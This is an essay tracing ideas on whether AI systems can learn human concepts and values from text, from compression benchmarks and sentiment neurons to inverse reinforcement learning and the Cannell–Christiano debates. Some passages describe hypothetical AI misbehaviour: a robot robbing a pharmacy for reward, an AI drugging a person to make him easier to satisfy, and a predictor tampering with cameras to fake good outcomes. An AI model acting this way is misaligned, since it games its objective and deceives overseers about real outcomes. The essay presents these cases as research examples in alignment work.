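A program that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving short codes to likely words and long codes to unlikely ones. The best code for a word takes about log₂(1/p) bits, the same number as above. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed measuring progress in AI by how well programs compress text. The usual test was Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Mahoney observed that answering "What are roses?" takes much the same knowledge as completing "Roses are ___".

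He claimed that perfect compression is harder than winning Turing's game. A machine can win by always giving the answer a person would most probably give, whereas a perfect compressor has to get the probability of every answer right. In a later essay on the subject, Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, spelled out the connection. Let P(s) be the probability that a person would write the string s. A machine that could compute P for every string could answer any question q by choosing each answer a with probability

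P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. Its answers would vary exactly as a person's do, so the judge would have nothing to go on. The proof assumes that everyone shares the same P. Mahoney thought that dropping this assumption only helps the machine, since a judge expects people to differ.

The proof covers only a perfect predictor, so it doesn't show how much a good but imperfect one understands. Mahoney used measurements to address that question. Experiments in which people guessed the next letter had put the information content of English at no more than 1.3 bits per character, in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. The best of the seven compression programs he tried needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland* and 1.94 on Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*.

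He then damaged the texts in three ways, by swapping pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. These swaps break spelling, grammar and meaning respectively, but they are reversible, so they leave the amount of information unchanged. The better compressors made more use of the grammar and meaning that the swaps destroyed. This is modest evidence for the idea about prediction, and it comes from programs that are not generally thought to understand the text they compress.

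In August 2006 Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, began offering prize money for compressing 100 megabytes of the English Wikipedia. Compression was also relevant to his work on agents. He had proved in 2000 that an agent with a goal, in an unknown environment that a computer could simulate, does best by assuming that the shortest program consistent with its observations so far controls that environment. Finding that program is a form of compression.

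Mahoney, who helped to run the contest, gave his reasons for it in the 2006 version of his *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. He wrote that people had tried for 50 years to write knowledge into programs by hand and had always failed, so he expected contestants to build programs that learn from raw text. He called it an open question whether raw text would be enough, but leaned towards thinking it would, because a blind person can answer a question about the colour of the sky after hearing the answer from someone else. Some knowledge, such as how to swim, doesn't come from words, but he could think of no way to test for it in words either. He therefore suggested that a machine could learn from language any knowledge that a conversation can reveal. He wrote that it was not known whether the contest would lead to AI.

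Hutter deletes twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about the web languages HTML and XML as an example in the Hutter Prize's list of questions and answers, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, which he has revised many times since 2006. Matching patterns is enough to restore some of the words. But filling the gap in "there are ___ types", which is followed by a list of two types, requires counting, and other gaps require knowing what the article is about. Hutter concludes that a program that restores deleted words as well as a person does should count as having the same understanding.

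### What the compressors missed

Mahoney predicted the method well but the scale poorly. On his page *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, he estimated that solving the AI problem would take 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text. At roughly four characters to a token, Olmo 3's pre-training data is more than two thousand times the top of that range. He also argued against a larger benchmark, because people process about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime, and with far more text a program could judge a sentence by counting how often it occurs, without learning any rules of grammar or meaning. Developers of language models instead used more text and found that it helped.

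The contest's rules also steered people away from the method that later worked, by excluding large neural networks trained in advance on other text, such as language models. Contestants must count the size of their decompression program as well as the compressed file, since otherwise they could hide Wikipedia inside the program. Hutter acknowledges that large neural networks compress text very well, but a trained network may be bigger than the file it compresses.

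Compression scores were a misleading measure of how near AI was. A reader's Slashdot post, *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, reported that Alexander Ratushnyak had compressed 100 megabytes of Wikipedia into 16,481,655 bytes. That was 1.319 bits per character, close to the upper estimate of 1.3 for people. By the early 2020s the record for a gigabyte of Wikipedia was about 116 megabytes, or 0.93 bits per character, and the winning programs still could not hold a conversation. Wikipedia's files contain markup that is easy to compress, so their scores are not comparable with the estimate for people. An average score also hides where the errors fall. Most of the saving comes from spelling, common phrases and grammar. Only a small share of the words in any text depend on understanding the events it describes, so a program can miss most of them and still score very well.

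### A network that learned what reviewers liked

The evidence improved in April 2017, when Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI looked inside a network that had learned only to predict text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained it for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte (roughly one character), without labels showing which reviews were favourable. At every step, the network stored a summary of the preceding text in 4,096 numbers, or units.

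The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones using those 4,096 numbers. With about a dozen labelled examples, it did as well as some systems trained on the full set of thousands. With the full set, it reached 91.8% accuracy on a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, where the previous best was 90.2%. The classifier relied almost entirely on one of the 4,096 units. On a separate set of film reviews, a single threshold on that unit's value classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% using all the units.

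They also tested whether the unit affected the network's writing by fixing it at its positive or negative extreme and generating reviews. At the positive extreme, the reviews described pants that fitted well and the "Best hammock ever!" At the negative extreme, they complained about blank packages and broken products, although some also contained cheerful sentences. This showed that the unit influenced the output and did not merely correlate with sentiment.

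A network trained to predict the next byte had therefore formed something like a human concept. The reason is the same as in the ice cream example. Whether the reviewer is pleased affects almost every later word in a review, so keeping track of it helps a lot with prediction.

The result was narrower than the headline. Radford and colleagues trained the network without labels, but they had chosen reviews because they wanted it to capture sentiment. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy rose by little over 1% as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold, and it ended slightly behind a method that counts short phrases. The researchers suggested that this was because product reviews contain nothing about hospitality or atmosphere. The network also did badly at judging how close two sentences were in meaning when they described scenes, such as a sea turtle hunting for fish.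 It had learned little beyond what its text was about, as the idea about prediction implies. Approving of a product is also very different from approving of a person's conduct, and to learn about conduct a network would need text in which people judge each other.

### Russell on literature as evidence

Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, proposed human writing as a source of values in a 2015 essay for Edge. He argued that AI researchers had worked on making machines pursue goals well and had neglected the choice of goal. The first reason he gave for thinking machines could learn human values was the amount of data about human actions, which includes "most of what has been written, filmed, or observed directly". He added that, "crucially", there is also data about people's attitudes to those actions.

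A machine learning human values from books would need to consider people's attitudes toward actions as well as the actions themselves. A detective novel usually has a murder near the beginning, and a machine that took everything people do in books as evidence of what they want would conclude that people want murders. It could learn otherwise from the grief of the other characters and the efforts of the police. Russell's own comparison was with customary international law, in which lawyers look at what states habitually do out of a sense of obligation.

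He suggested giving a machine a very wide range of hypotheses about human values and making it averse to risk. Before taking any serious action, it would talk with people at length and undertake "an extended exploration of our literature and history" to find out what they want. He did not expect this to be easy, since people are inconsistent and weak-willed, values differ from place to place, and nobody knew how much harm a small error would do in a very capable machine. But he thought the task no harder in principle than learning how the rest of the world works, much as Hibbard had argued in 2012.

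Russell had in mind inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal that best explains an agent's observed behaviour. A household robot sees its owner make coffee in the morning and infers that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. It learns to serve someone who wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Literature would give such a machine more behaviour to explain, but Russell did not suggest that the machine should learn to predict the text.

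Russell kept this pairing in later versions. His slides for the talk *AI: The Story So Far* present the "vast amounts of evidence" about human behaviour and attitudes alongside inverse reinforcement learning and a cooperative form of it, in which the person also tries to teach the robot. The third of three principles for beneficial machines in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

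In his newsletter summary of the book, Rohin Shah reported that Russell expected AI to need several conceptual breakthroughs, for example in language and common sense. On that view, researchers would have to solve language understanding before a machine could read novels. Shah disagreed and could imagine powerful systems arising from learning alone.

Practical work at the time mostly used demonstrations. A January 2020 Quanta Magazine article on Russell's programme described a two-armed robot at the University of Texas that watched a person put a fork to the left of a plate. At first the robot could not determine whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table, an instance of Yudkowsky's point that many rules can fit the same examples. A few more demonstrations resolved the ambiguity, which a sentence in an etiquette book would have resolved immediately.

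Russell returned to books in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He said that people learn about others from novels, by seeing the characters' choices and sometimes their motives, and that machines could build "a general prior about human preferences" in the same way. The machine would start with these general beliefs and adjust them for each individual, for example after learning that someone is a vegan and voted for Donald Trump. Although the interview appeared after the GPT-3 paper, Russell still treated reading as one source of evidence for a separate process of inference. He clearly stated the claim that AI could learn human values from human data, and he extended it to writing earlier than most, but he did not discuss text prediction.

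### Davis and the admirable dead

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the whole problem was easier than Russell did. His *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015) reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warns that giving an AI the right values may be extremely hard. Bostrom had pointed out that a definition of a moral term would ultimately have to be expressed as operations on a computer's memory. Davis replied that this resembles 1960s arguments that machines could never be intelligent, and that the same objection could be made about vision, which Bostrom assumed researchers would solve.

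Davis forecast that understanding ethics as people today understand it would be "one of the easier problems facing AI". He also thought an intelligent machine could not avoid understanding it, because a system that follows stories has to grasp what the characters think is right. Bostrom's superintelligence, which manipulates people expertly, would need to know what they consider moral, because they would not trust something that seemed amoral. Davis comes close to saying that moral concepts form as a by-product of other abilities.

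Davis then proposed a minimal safeguard. The designers pick admirable people who have died, so that the AI cannot manipulate their preferences. The AI knows about them from biographies on the web. The designers then instruct it: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." Davis meant this as a standard that would stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving people, not as a guide to everyday decisions. He conceded that it would be impossible without an AI that had very powerful understanding.

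Davis's proposal resembles the way people now use language models more closely than most forecasts from before GPT-2 do. The designers write an instruction in plain English and rely on what the machine has learned from the web to give the instruction meaning, which is the easy-access claim. Davis did not explain how the machine would learn to understand the biographies, so he made no forecast about text prediction.

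Davis also saw no obvious technical obstacle to making an AI act morally once it understood what people consider moral. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), a reply on the blog of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, disagreed. It argued, much as Muehlhauser had to Hibbard, that an AI could understand human morality without being motivated to act on it.

MIRI also raised a problem of timing. If engineers write an instruction such as "do what Gandhi would want" before the AI is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "want" in code themselves. If they wait until the AI can work out what the words mean, they need a prior reason to trust its answer. Language models partly avoid this problem because developers pre-train them on text before giving them any task, so the system has some understanding of the words while it is still too weak to be dangerous. This does not answer the objection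 about motives, and it leaves open whether developers who can trust a weak system can also trust a strong one.

### A robot that learned from stories

Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes Quixote, a system that Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the university designed to teach agents how to behave. It built on Riedl's earlier program Scheherazade, which collected simple stories about a situation from people on the internet and combined them into a plot graph, a map of which events normally happen and in what order. For a visit to a pharmacy, the graph might include queuing, paying and leaving with the medicine. Quixote converts the graph into rewards. In remarks included in Slashdot's *Robots Could Learn Human Values By Reading Stories, Research Suggests* (2016), Riedl explained that the agent tries different things over many thousands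 of simulations and gets a reward each time it does something similar to an event in the story.

The World Economic Forum (2016) described one of the tests, in which Riedl and Harrison told a simulated robot to fetch drugs from a pharmacy and bring them home. If the robot is rewarded only for arriving home with the drugs, robbing the pharmacy gets the reward and may be the quickest solution. The robot does better by behaving as customers do when it is rewarded for acting like the protagonist of the stories. Riedl and Harrison reported that these rewards prevented what they called "psychotic-appearing behavior".

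In WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, Harrison said that stories were a practical way to teach values because they are plentiful and full of information about what people find important, whereas teaching by demonstration would take an enormous number of demonstrations. Riedl cautioned that Quixote's stories were simple, with clear right and wrong answers, and that AI could not yet really understand the novels and films people produce.

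Of the proposals to learn values from text, this one produced a working agent. It claims both that an AI would learn values from human data and that it would adopt them, since the values in the stories become the agent's reward. But the agent did not need a concept of theft. It learned which steps earn reward in one kind of errand. If the pharmacy's card reader broke, the graph built from the stories would help only if a storyteller had thought of that. The researchers also chose the subject of the stories and designed how they were converted into rewards, so the agent developed no moral values that they had not planned.

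### Measuring attitudes in text

Other researchers asked whether a program could pick up people's attitudes from ordinary text that nobody had written to teach machines. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted a psychological test to find out. In the original test, people sort words by pressing keys, and most are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do.

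Caliskan and colleagues applied the idea to word embeddings that others had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. For each word w they computed how much closer it lies to a set of pleasant words than to a set of unpleasant ones:

s(w) = average cos(w, pleasant) − average cos(w, unpleasant)

The cosine, cos, measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The researchers then subtracted the average s of the insect names from that of the flower names and divided the result by the spread of s over all the names. This gave 1.50, compared with 1.35 from the same kind of calculation on the reaction times of 32 people. The first figure is calculated over words and the second over people, so only their direction and rough strength are comparable.

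The embeddings also reproduced prejudice. Names common among white Americans lay closer to pleasant words than names common among black Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. In a related test, how strongly an occupation was associated with women correlated at 0.90 with the share of its workers who were women. So text does contain information about what people like and dislike, and a learner can extract it without being designed to. But text mixes attitudes that people would defend with others they would be ashamed of, and Russell's machine, reading our literature to find out what we want, would need some way to tell these apart.

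In *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Moral Choices* (2019), Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski, Constantin Rothkopf and Kristian Kersting studied judgments of conduct rather than pleasantness. They used a Google network that turns whole sentences into lists of numbers to compare questions such as "Should I kill people?" with two answers, along the lines of "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". An action's score is the question's closeness to the positive answer minus its closeness to the negative one, added up over several wordings. They concluded that text contains a recoverable imprint of people's moral choices. In 2020, a follow-up from the same group found that the scores depend on context, so that killing time is scored as acceptable and killing people is not.

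This result is the closest to direct evidence of unplanned moral concepts from before GPT-3, but it has two weaknesses. Google had trained the sentence network partly on labelled pairs of sentences, so the result can't be credited to text prediction alone. And a question might be closer to "no" just because it contains an unpleasant word, as insect names are closer to unpleasant words, without the network having a moral concept.

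### The octopus

While these results were accumulating, Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University made the opposite forecast about text. In their 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*, they argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Their argument grew out of a dispute that began in 2018, when a blog post set off a long exchange on Twitter, according to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*.

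They begin with definitions. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, which they write as

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers are trying to get across), and M contains the pairs that go together. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. The next premise is that a language model's training data contain only members of E. The crucial premise is that expressions alone don't carry enough information to work out which intents they go with, however many of them there are. It follows that no amount of text prediction can teach a system M. Bender and Koller add a consequence for behaviour, which is that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of Turing's test.

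A story illustrates the premises. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because such messages mainly serve to keep people company. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept the reply, but she supplies all the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O cannot help, because that requires connecting words to real things and reasoning about them.

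Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the emergency as a prompt, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They also cited evidence that language models succeed through shortcuts. BERT, a text-trained network from Google, had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers then added versions of the questions in which negating one piece reversed the answer, so that cue words no longer predicted it, and BERT's performance fell to chance.

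Mahoney's remark about the blind person, made fourteen years earlier, in effect answers the bear test. The test is conducted entirely in words, and if words can teach any knowledge they can test, an octopus that had read the right texts could pass. The octopus fails partly because it has overheard only two islanders chatting, whereas a library has chapters on bears, sticks and rope by people who handled them. The story therefore doesn't show how much of the failure comes from having only linguistic form and how much from having very little of it. The GPT-2 result doesn't show this either, because GPT-2 was small. The remaining disagreement is about new problems. Bender and Koller think a system that knows only words will fail with a device nobody has written about, while Mahoney's principle implies that it need not.

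In the Hutter Prize answers, Hutter argues that people codify meaning by relating words to other words. Novels contain many descriptions such as a white house to the right of a beautiful tree, and he thinks a system could use enough of them to work out the meanings of nouns and prepositions and build a picture of space without having seen anything. He cites the writer Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. She is a poor example because her teacher spelled words into her hand while she touched the things they named, which gave her the connection to the world that Bender and Koller ask for.

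One can also accept Bender and Koller's conclusion and still expect a model to learn human concepts from text. A model can group cases and recognise new ones without a link to a speaker's intent. They allow that O may learn which words are interchangeable, and that what it learns reflects the intents of A and B. That is enough to produce the kind of structure Radford and colleagues found, whatever one calls it.

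The argument also has less force for moral concepts than for physical ones. Its best examples are objects that O has never seen and could not recognize. Bender and Koller note that intents can also concern abstract things, such as bank accounts, and promises are abstract too. People learn which excuses for breaking a promise are good ones largely from what others say about them, and much of that is in writing. An octopus that had read a few thousand novels would still not know how to use a coconut, but it would have read about many friends who forgave someone like Ana for staying with a sick child, and many others who refused to forgive someone for accepting a better invitation.

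## Knowing what people value and giving it to a machine as a goal

Suppose a machine has read all those novels and has also observed a man called Tom so closely that it can predict everything he will do and say. It predicts that when a colleague offers Tom a cigarette, he will take it nine times in ten, and that he will often say afterwards that he wants to give up. The machine also does Tom's shopping and has to decide whether to buy cigarettes. It can predict both his smoking and his stated wish to quit, but it can't work out from those predictions which of the two to act on. To decide, it needs a goal that ranks outcomes from better to worse, and its predictions only rank them by likelihood.

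In April 2015, Jacob Cannell and Paul Christiano argued about how to get from the first ranking to the second in the comments under Sotala's post on concept safety. Cannell believed that good learners end up with much the same concepts, and he thought that enough data on human behaviour would reveal human goals as well. Christiano thought that nobody knew how to extract those goals, even with perfect data.

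### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ambiguity

Cannell's method was inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell also favoured. It infers a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. In his slides, Russell calls this function "a succinct explanation" of what the observed agent is doing. The function is more useful than a copy of the behaviour. For example, a robot that knows its owner goes to the kitchen for coffee can still find coffee when the kitchen is closed.

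More than one reward function always fits a person's observed behavior. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. More observation can remove some of the rest. A woman who walks to work past a park may like the park or may be taking the shortest route, and her route when a road is closed could show which. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a third kind, which comes from human error and which observation may never remove.

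The first programs for inverse reinforcement learning assumed that people always choose the best action. Many later ones assume "noisy rationality", which means that people choose better actions more often. For a yes-or-no choice where "no" is worth 0 and "yes" is worth r, the rule is

p = e^(br) / (e^(br) + 1)

Here p is the probability of "yes", and b measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward. If b is 0, the person chooses at random. If b is large and positive, the person almost always takes the better option.

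Tom accepts nine cigarettes in ten, so p is 0.9, which requires br to be about 2.2. One solution is r = 1 and b = 2.2, meaning that Tom wants the cigarette and is mostly rational. Another is r = −1 and b = −2.2, meaning that he dislikes it and is more likely to take an option the worse it is for him. Both predict the same behaviour. Watching him for another ten years would give a more precise value for br but would not reveal the sign of r. Watching his other choices doesn't help either. If Tom accepts coffee 73% of the time, the first solution values coffee at about 0.45 and the second at about −0.45.

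Programmers can exclude the second solution by requiring b to be positive, as noisy rationality does. That seems right for the coffee, but Tom might say the second solution is closer to the truth for the cigarettes. Either way, programmers have to assume something about Tom that can't be inferred from his choices.

### Cannell's proposal and Christiano's reply

Cannell proposed this in reply to a reader who worried that an AI would learn "good" only as a word its programmers say, and would torture them until they said it. He suggested training one large model to predict a suitable record of human behaviour. The model would include a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible history, and training would select the function that best explained what people did. Engineers could then combine this function with a better model of the world and a longer planning horizon. The machine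 might rely heavily on explicit moral instruction at first, but Cannell expected it to develop a more sophisticated understanding later.

Christiano replied with a problem he had already posed elsewhere, the "easy goal inference problem". He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and asked for any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. The problem is "easy" because nothing remains to observe or predict, but he still considered it wide open.

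Christiano also forecast in the post that ordinary progress in AI would probably produce systems that predict human behaviour fairly well and match expert performance, so he was interested in what would still be missing. A simple model of human error is good enough for driving from one place to another, but he doubted that it would be for designing a city or running a company. To do better than the people it learns from, a machine has to distinguish their mistakes from the rest of their behaviour. "The error model isn't an afterthought", he wrote, because it determines what the machine keeps and what it discards.

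Cannell thought the problem was tractable. He estimated that, with unlimited computing power, a program to predict a person's decisions would need only a line or two of code for its objective, and a program to extract a utility function might need a few hundred lines. He added that with so much data, the programmer's starting assumptions would hardly matter.

Christiano argued that if the data overwhelm the assumptions built into the model, training produces whatever predicts best, and labelling one part of the model "utility function" does not make that part represent a person's values. He would have been very surprised if a separate part of the brain held those values. In his example, the labelled part uses a full model of the person to predict their next action, then rewards exactly that action. The whole model then predicts extremely well, but a more powerful machine that pursued this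 "utility function" would try to do whatever the person would have done anyway, including their mistakes.

Cannell proposed an engineering test. Researchers could record experts playing Atari video games. A program that copied the experts would also copy their errors, but a program that inferred that they were trying to raise the score could beat them. Christiano agreed that inferring the goal would probably work better than copying, but he did not think existing methods would reach perfect play, however much data they had. He thought most or all of them would end up reproducing the expert's most common move in each position. If an expert makes the same mistake every time, the explanation that best fits the data is that she wants the result. To recognise it as a mistake, a program has to accept a slightly worse fit because of some prior assumption about what people want, and Cannell had just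 dismissed such assumptions as unimportant.

Cannell then wrote out the standard equations for an agent that learns from reward. The central one gives the value of taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s, a, s′) [R(s′) + gV(s′)]

The sum runs over every situation s′ that might come next. The model p gives the probability of reaching s′, R is the reward there, V is the value of continuing from there, and g discounts the future. The agent takes the action with the highest Q. After writing this equation, Cannell conceded that "the model and reward functions are not really well distinguished". Because the equation multiplies them, either can compensate for the other.

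For example, a woman who always carries an umbrella may think rain is 90% likely and mind getting wet a little, or think it is 10% likely and mind nine times as much. The probability multiplied by how much she minds is the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell from her behavior how much she minds getting wet.

Cannell's second version tried to separate the two. He proposed to limit the model of the world to roughly the complexity of the human cortex and to train it first, partly on situations in which nobody acts. The program would then learn the reward from people's actions. In the umbrella case, the program would learn about the weather before it saw the woman, which helps if she believes what the program has learned. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, a later paper, shows formally that a program can infer systematically wrong values if it ignores the concepts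 a person is using. For example, someone may always take the long road home because they don't think of the new bridge as a way across.

Christiano pointed out that the first version allowed subtler substitutions, such as a reward of 1 whenever the last action matches the predicted human one. Cannell maintained that his second version avoided them. But he expected later versions to need increasingly detailed models of the brain, and he concluded that the approach, taken all the way, "seems to require reverse engineering the brain".

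### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann formalized Christiano's suspicion. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p now stands for a planner, meaning whatever process, biases included, turns the reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every situation.

Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. A machine cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Its regret is the shortfall from the best it could have done, and whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

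Scientists also have many theories that fit any set of data, and they deal with this by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then construct three absurd pairs, described here as if they were accounts of Tom:

- The planner follows Tom's policy whatever the reward, and the reward is always zero. Tom smokes, works and sees his friends, but cares about nothing.
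- The planner takes whatever gives the most reward immediately, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy prescribes. Tom's only wish is to do what he does.
- The signs of both parts of the previous pair are reversed. Tom hates everything he does and always picks what he hates most.

Each pair needs a program for Tom's policy plus a few extra lines. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than these. The second pair resembles Christiano's example of a utility function that rewards the predicted action.

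The sign problem also has a general form. If a sensible pair (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), whose planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Reversing the signs takes very little code, so the two pairs are about equally complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting examples, that a sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those people has to specify how strong this bias is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as sensible also varies, since Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that the submitted version assumed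 this extra complexity without justifying it, but raised the paper's score after reading Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation.

This half of the argument is still the more doubtful one. If human brains work by combining something like a planner with something like a reward, the shortest program for Tom's policy might contain both. The absurd pairs, which include the whole policy, would then be no shorter than the sensible one. So the strength of the conjecture depends partly on whether Christiano was right to doubt that the brain keeps its values in a separate part. The sign problem doesn't depend on this, because the correct pair would at best be slightly shorter than its opposite, by a margin that can change with the programming language.

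*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the paper, explains that two physics theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, but two accounts of a person's preferences may not be. Two accounts of Tom can agree on everything he will ever do, yet a machine would buy him cigarettes under one and hide them under the other. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction between predicting people and satisfying their preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how we treat things as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them, but an account that is good for prediction may be useless for satisfying someone's preferences.

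People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine would need some of these too. Russell makes one such assumption in his slides, where he argues that a robot unsure of human goals will let a person switch it off, because the person will do so only if that leads to a better outcome. A robot that took the perverse planner seriously would conclude that being switched off leads to a worse outcome.

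Looking inside a person to see how they make decisions can help an observer infer what they want. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. She probably wants the money if she estimated the odds from the cards, but she probably wants Bob to win if she judged from his confident manner that he had the better hand. The observer can distinguish these cases only by knowing which parts of Alice's brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner. That is a question about concepts, so a machine that shared ours would have an advantage, although it would still need the normative assumptions.

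Even a nearly correct guess about someone's goals can be dangerous. Suppose a machine can give Tom a drug that makes him adore one tune and changes little else. The machine assigns a 95% probability that the drug would not change what is really good for him, and a 5% probability that it would, so that his new passion would count. Leaving him alone is worth 50. Drugging him is worth 49 if the passion doesn't count and 1,000 if it does, because the tune is so easy to play. The expected value of the drug is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 49, or about 97, so the machine drugs him. The numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann derive the general pattern. Hibbard found that his own plan had a similar flaw, because an AI would alter people to make them easier to satisfy.

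### Wei Dai on situations nobody has met

The computer engineer Wei Dai later raised two concerns in the thread under Sotala's post. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumed that people acted near-optimally, with fixed goals in a fixed environment. He found this reasonable for teaching a robot to grasp things but not for learning high-level values. He worried more that a capable AI could think of strategies, or bring about states of the world, far from anything in its training and tests. He thought nobody could be confident about how it would behave there without theoretical guarantees.

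Cannell doubted that such guarantees were possible for anything as complex as general AI. He expected AI systems to keep learning after their release, as people do, and thought they needed only to be better than humans.

Dai saw three problems with learning values this way. First, the AI would have to recognise when it was unsure and ask, and a single overconfident mistake might be disastrous. Second, asking would slow the AI down, because it would think much faster than the people it consulted, so developers willing to ask less often would have an advantage over careful ones. Third, Dai did not know his own values for the strange worlds that advanced technology might make possible, joking that "my own training set was too small". He wanted an AI that would work out his values as he would, by doing philosophy, and doubted that steady progress on learning well-defined values would produce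 one.

Unlike the others, the last problem would remain even with better data. Even Christiano's table records only what a person would do when first faced with a strange situation, and Dai's first reaction might differ from the view he would hold after years of thought.

Cannell replied that our own world would seem exotic to our recent ancestors, and that people already explore unfamiliar worlds through thought experiments and science fiction. He also proposed testing AIs of roughly human ability in simulated worlds, starting with ones that had medieval knowledge or less, so that the AIs would not know they were being tested. Designs that behaved well would move on to more modern simulations. He argued that there would be more evidence of benevolence for the designs that passed than there is for humans. Dai thought this "a pretty low bar", though he accepted that it might be the best anyone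 could realistically hope for.

### Asking whether things are going well

Christiano still saw a use for a good predictor. In the reply where he doubted that the brain has a separate utility function, he agreed that one could extract something simpler, a map from what a person perceives to their answer to "does it seem like things are going well?" He said that most of his own work on controlling AI relied on capabilities like this.

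The map avoids the problem of dividing Tom into a reward and a planner. Answering a question is behaviour, so a model that predicts behaviour well can predict his answers. After an evening with his colleague, Tom might answer that he is annoyed with himself for smoking again, which supplies the judgement about his own mistakes that the programmer would otherwise have to assume. His answer may be wrong, and the machine still has to decide how much weight to give it, but it is better evidence about the sign of r than the cigarettes he accepted.

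Asking a language model for a judgement is similar. A user can describe Tom's evening and ask whether it went well for him, and the model will usually answer much as people would. Because people write so much about each other's mistakes, pre-training text contains many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour alone. Models agree closely with human annotators on moral questions, which suggests that they can use these assumptions. Someone deciding whether to buy Tom's cigarettes can therefore get a sensible opinion without a theory of human error.

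Christiano's map, however, takes in everything Tom perceives, while a language model gets a description whose writer has already decided what matters. The map also predicts one particular person's answer, whereas a language model's answer draws on many writers and on the preferences of the people who shaped its fine-tuning. A reward model is closer to the map because developers train it directly on people's judgments.

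Both the map and the language model can be wrong when appearances mislead. Christiano later made this problem central to his research. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a machine that predicts what cameras will show and searches for actions that lead to good-looking futures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras to show happy people whatever is really happening. A person watching the screens would say things were going well, and a perfect map would predict that answer. A language model can make the same mistake if the description it gets is false.

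The verdicts also depend on the judgment of the people who give them. A resident can say whether she likes the drawings for a new city, but her answer may change after she has lived there for thirty years. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Using the map to reject plans that people would find appalling is fairly safe if people can understand the plans. Searching millions of plans for the one with the most favourable predicted answer is much riskier, because the search will also find plans that make people answer wrongly.

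Someone has to connect a machine's answer about what is good for a person to the machine's actions. Tom's shopping assistant might contain a language model that outputs, when prompted, that Tom would be better off without cigarettes. If its programmers set the assistant to reorder whatever he bought last month, and that included cigarettes, it will still order them.

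## Ordinary machine learning guided by human judgement

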